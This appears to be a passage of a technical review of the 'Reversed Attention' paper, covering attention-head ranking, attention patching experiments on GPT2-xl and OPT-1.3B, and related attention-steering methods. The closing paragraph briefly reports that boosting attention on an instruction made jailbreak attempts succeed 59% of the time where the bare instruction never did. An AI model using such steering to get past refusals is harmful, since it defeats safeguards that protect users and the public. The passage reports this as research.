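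*Scaling Attention Head Analysis* is closer to Reversed Attention because it computes the gradient of a contrastive loss with respect to the attention maps. This gradient corresponds to the table E in the derivation, before the step through softmax. Its scores correlate with the effects of modifying heads directly and need over 96% less computation, which made it feasible to study 50 linguistic phenomena across four models and four language directions.

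Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and observe how the output changes. Activation patching requires one forward pass per replacement. Attribution patching instead multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that this requires two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. That is only one more forward pass than Reversed Attention requires.

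The approximation can be very good for the heads with the largest effects. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compared attribution patching with full activation patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.983, and their top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the order was much less reliable among heads with small effects. In a perturbation test, errors low in the ranking probably matter less than errors near the top.

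*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares such methods on four tasks and five models. The methods that did best at locating important components and the connections between them were attribution methods and mask optimisation, which trains a set of switches to find out which components a model can do without. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, describes a scoring rule much like Katz and Wolf's: the area under a curve that tracks how faithfully circuits of increasing size reproduce the model's behaviour. These results support using gradients to find important components, but they don't support the norm of R in particular. Attribution patching is the natural alternative for ranking heads, since it needs nearly as little compute and takes account of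 each head's output.

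## Changing a model's answers by adding the maps to its attention

Katz and Wolf also describe R as a correction to the model's attention. In their last experiment, attention patching, they apply this correction directly and check whether the model's answers improve. They test GPT2-xl and OPT-1.3B on 13 short tasks, most of them from the ranking experiments.

### The procedure

Take the task of capitalising a word. A prompt without solved examples contains just a word such as "cow" in a question-and-answer template, and the correct continuation is "Cow". Katz and Wolf collect 25 prompts of this kind with known answers. They run a forward and a backward pass on each, using the correct answer as the editing target, and keep the R map of every head. They then average the 25 maps for each head. When the model runs on a new prompt, every head uses

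A′ = A + c R̄

in place of A, where R̄ is the head's averaged map and c is the patching coefficient, which the paper calls a learning rate. They set c to −30 for both models and all tasks. It has to be negative because a token that should gain attention has a negative entry in R.

Katz and Wolf add R̄ to the "forward pass attention map", which they define as the output of softmax. This is a slightly odd place to add it, since R is the gradient for the query-key products, which the model computes before softmax.

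All prompts for a task must have the same number of tokens, because a map for seven tokens doesn't fit a nine-token prompt. They also need the same format, so that each row and column of a map matches the same part of the template in every prompt. If the test prompts contain solved examples, the 25 source prompts must contain the same number. For each task, Katz and Wolf build sets of equal-length prompts and pick one set at random.

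As a baseline, they do the same with averaged forward attention maps and a coefficient of 1. This version doesn't use the answers.

### Why it can work

Every row of R sums to 0, so every row of A′ still sums to 1, and the patch only moves attention from some tokens to others. The table E gives the rate at which the loss changes with each attention weight. If R comes from the same prompt that the model is running on, the patch therefore changes the loss by approximately

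ΔL ≈ c Σ_ij E_ij R_ij = (c / √d) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij (E_ij − m_i)²

The inner sum is the variance of row i of E, weighted by attention. A variance can't be negative, so a small negative c lowers the loss unless all the variances are zero. This change helps most in rows where the head attends to tokens with very different effects on the answer. When all heads change at once, their first-order effects add up.

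In the three-token row from the derivation, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the row of E is (1, −1, 0). The variance of that row of E, weighted by the attention, is 0.81. With c = −2, the attention becomes (0.495, 0.3975, 0.1075), and the loss falls by about 2/8 × 0.81, or 0.20.

With c = −30, the same row becomes (−0.975, 1.7625, 0.2125). The weights still sum to 1, but the head now subtracts the first token's value from its output, which ordinary attention can't do. The formula predicts that the loss falls by 3.04, which is impossible if the loss starts at 1.61 (a target probability of 0.2), because the loss can't go below zero. So the first-order argument supports the direction of the patch but doesn't guarantee that such a large step helps. Real entries of E may be much smaller than in this example, and Katz and Wolf don't report how often the patched weights leave the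 range from 0 to 1.

Katz and Wolf could have avoided the problem by adding (c/√d)E to the scores before softmax. For small steps, this changes the attention weights by the same amounts as adding cR after softmax. For large steps, softmax keeps every weight between 0 and 1. In the example, a coefficient of −30 would give weights of roughly (0.001, 0.991, 0.008).

None of this guarantees an improvement on a new prompt, where the first-order change in the loss is c times the sum of the products of R̄ and that prompt's own E. This change is negative only if the positions that helped or hurt in the 25 source prompts tend to do the same in the new one. The experiment is a reasonable way to test whether they do.

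### Results

The table shows the model's accuracy on prompts without solved examples, before and after patching with R, and the unpatched model's accuracy on prompts with ten solved examples. In choose-middle-of-3, the model must repeat the second of three words. In next-item, it must continue a sequence (13 after 12), and in landmark-country, it must name the country where a landmark is.

| Task | GPT2-xl, no examples | GPT2-xl, patched | GPT2-xl, ten examples | OPT-1.3B, no examples | OPT-1.3B, patched | OPT-1.3B, ten examples |
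|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Choose-middle-of-3 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Next-item | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Antonym | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Landmark-country | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

On the capitalisation task, GPT2-xl goes from never giving the right answer to giving it 94% of the time, with no change to its weights and no examples in the prompt. But the gains vary widely between tasks. On OPT-1.3B without examples, accuracy rises by more than 0.2 on six of the 13 tasks and by at most 0.03 on the other seven, including English-French translation, where it stays at 0.00.

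Patching can also help when the prompt already contains examples. With one example, it raises OPT-1.3B's score from 0.20 to 0.57 on antonyms and from 0.01 to 0.90 on capitalisation. It occasionally lowers the score slightly. On landmark-country with ten examples, OPT-1.3B drops from 0.50 to 0.42.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Every next-item score is a multiple of 1/32, rounded to two decimals, which suggests that the test set had 32 prompts and that a gap of 0.03 amounts to one answer. Katz and Wolf again give no error bars, and they used only one set of prompts per task, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary with a different set.

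Adding forward maps has mixed results. With one example in the prompt, it raises GPT2-xl's score on next-item from 0.28 to 0.66. Katz and Wolf find this surprising and suggest that averaging brings out the patterns common to a task's prompts and reduces noise. But with ten examples, it lowers GPT2-xl's score from 0.97 to 0.00 on choose-middle-of-3, and from 0.96 to 0.00 on picking out the animal from three words.

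These collapses may have happened because the patched maps were too large. Rows of A and rows of the averaged forward map both sum to 1, so rows of the patched map sum to 2 unless the software rescales them, which the paper doesn't mention. Without rescaling, every head would add about twice as much as usual to the residual stream. An equal mixture of the two maps would have been a fairer baseline. The patch with R doesn't have this problem, and it probably also shrinks, like the error signal, when the model is doing well, whereas forward maps stay the same size however accurate the model is.

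### Where the gains are largest

On OPT-1.3B without examples, the four tasks with the largest gains are choose-middle-of-3 (0.11 to 1.00), picking out the animal (0.18 to 1.00), capitalisation (0.01 to 0.78) and picking out the adjective from a list with verbs (0.22 to 0.96). In three of these the answer is already in the prompt, and in capitalisation only the capital letter is missing. Synonyms, translation and landmarks, which need a word from outside the prompt, gain 0.01 or nothing.

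Katz and Wolf don't discuss this pattern, so this explanation is an inference. A patch changes where heads attend but can't directly change how they process the tokens they attend to. If some heads already copy the words they attend to, moving their attention to the right word may be enough to produce the answer. In choose-middle-of-3, the right word may be in the same position in every prompt, and a fixed map could then direct attention there. To name a landmark's country, the model has to retrieve a fact, and more attention to the landmark's name may not be enough.

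The pattern has exceptions. Next-item gains 0.44 on OPT-1.3B although the answer isn't in the prompt. Turning a singular noun into a plural gains nothing (0.09 before and after), although "glues" differs from "glue" by only one letter. Thirteen tasks are too few to tell whether the pattern holds. A better test would be to patch the model on two tasks that use the same prompts, one that requires repeating a word and one that requires transforming it.

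### The comparison with prompting

Katz and Wolf conclude that patching achieves similar results to prompting with solved examples, "without the need to provide examples for the model to learn from". The table supports the claim of similar results for capitalisation and choose-middle-of-3. On the other three tasks, patching without examples scores well below prompting with ten examples. The gap is even wider for some tasks outside the table. On forming plurals, OPT-1.3B scores 0.09 with the patch and 0.96 with ten examples.

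The second part is true only of the final prompt. The patched model has drawn on 25 labelled answers, more than twice as many as a ten-example prompt contains. But patching uses them once, in advance, and doesn't lengthen later prompts. That could help someone with thousands of prompts in the same template, but for anyone with just a few, putting the examples in the prompt is simpler and usually at least as accurate.

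Katz and Wolf say that training the model on the same 25 answers with full gradient descent outperforms patching, though they don't give figures. This is unsurprising, since training can also change the value and output matrices and the MLP layers. Katz and Wolf call the experiment a proof of concept, and say this is why they didn't tune the coefficient for individual tasks or models. They say it is meant to validate that R "reflects the model's desired attention".

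The results support a narrower version of that claim, that the averaged maps contain information about a task that carries over to new prompts. They don't show that training the model on the task would produce this attention pattern, because training changes all the other weights too. Katz and Wolf also don't patch with maps from wrong answers or from a different task. Either control would help show how much of the gain depends on the right answers and how much comes from a more general effect, such as making the model more likely to repeat words from the prompt.

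### Other ways to steer attention

In 2023, about a year before *Reversed Attention*, Qingru Zhang and colleagues introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering), which also edits attention while the model runs. *Reversed Attention* doesn't cite it. Katz and Wolf write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explored intervening on attention maps in the way they do, which may be true of their exact method.

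With PASTA, a user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction. In selected heads, the software multiplies the attention on all other tokens by a small factor and rescales each row to sum to 1. If the user marks the second token of the three-token row and the factor is 0.01, the attention changes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.02, 0.98, 0.003). In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested PASTA on prompts that state a fact, replace it with a new one, and then ask a question. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, favoured the new fact 45% of the time without PASTA and 97% when PASTA highlighted the new fact.

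Choosing the heads for PASTA takes a separate search. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search with InstABoost, which adds the same constant B to the scores of all instruction tokens, before softmax, in every head and layer. This multiplies their share relative to the other tokens by e^B. If e^B is 5 and the second token is the instruction, the example row becomes about (0.27, 0.68, 0.05). On tasks that ask Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer with a given emotion, the average success rate was 0.69 with the instruction alone, 0.82 with PASTA and 0.88 with InstABoost. If B is too large, the model may neglect the rest of the prompt, including details it needs for the answer.

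Li and colleagues' method, SEKA, works one step earlier, on the keys. They compute a text's keys twice, once with a relevant question after it and once with an irrelevant one, and use the differences to choose heads. They also use these keys to compute directions associated with relevance. While the model runs, SEKA amplifies the part of each marked token's key that lies along those directions, which changes the token's attention scores. SEKA raised Qwen3-4B's result on the changed facts to 99%. Random directions in the same heads still gave 95%, so the learned directions explain only a small part of the gain on this test.

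SEKA is also fast, because it never needs the full attention table and so works with FlashAttention. It added 0.03 seconds per prompt in a test with long texts, while PASTA added 1.03. Attention patching could avoid that cost too, though Katz and Wolf don't mention it. Since the addition comes after softmax, the output of a patched head is

o_i + c Σ_j R̄_ij v_j

The software can compute the first term with FlashAttention and add the second separately, using the stored map.

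All three methods require someone to mark the part of the prompt that matters, but they don't need a fixed template, so the marked text can have any length and position. Patching with R needs no marked text. It uses known answers and a backward pass to compute a gradient, which indicates the positions where each head should increase or decrease its attention. However, it requires prompts of a fixed length.

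The formula for the patched output also shows that patching is close to activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal representations. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use gradients to build such vectors in *GRAINS*. They measure how much each prompt token contributes to the model's preference between a preferred and a dispreferred answer. They mask the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer, and separately the three that most favour the other, and record how the model's internal state changes each time. From 50 samples they extract one steering vector per layer, which they add at every token position. The vectors raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 13.22%. These vectors are the same for every prompt, whereas the term that patching adds is a mixture of the current prompt's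 values, so it can carry "Cow" on one prompt and "Bunny" on the next.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid ordinary gradients because, when the model is already confident, these can be close to zero even for a token that matters. They use Integrated Gradients instead, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. R has the same weakness as ordinary gradients. Attention sinks and other saturated heads also contribute almost nothing to the patch, even if moving their attention would help a lot.

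A more recent method computes a new correction for each prompt. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) let the model write a first answer, convert its attention queries into sparse features, and use gradient steps to move those features towards the average for a desired kind of answer. They favour queries partly because softmax still runs afterwards, so each head's output remains an ordinary weighted average of the values, which attention patching with a large coefficient does not guarantee.

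### Hopes for aligned models

In their ethics statement, Katz and Wolf hope that future work on editing and training will contribute to "better and more aligned models" rather than to harmful content. Their experiments don't test this, since the tasks involve capital letters and antonyms rather than honesty or safety. A patch also pushes the model towards whatever answers its user supplies, good or bad. Guardieiro and colleagues' results show that attention steering can be used for good or harm. In their jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, the instruction alone never succeeded, but with InstABoost it succeeded 59% of the time.
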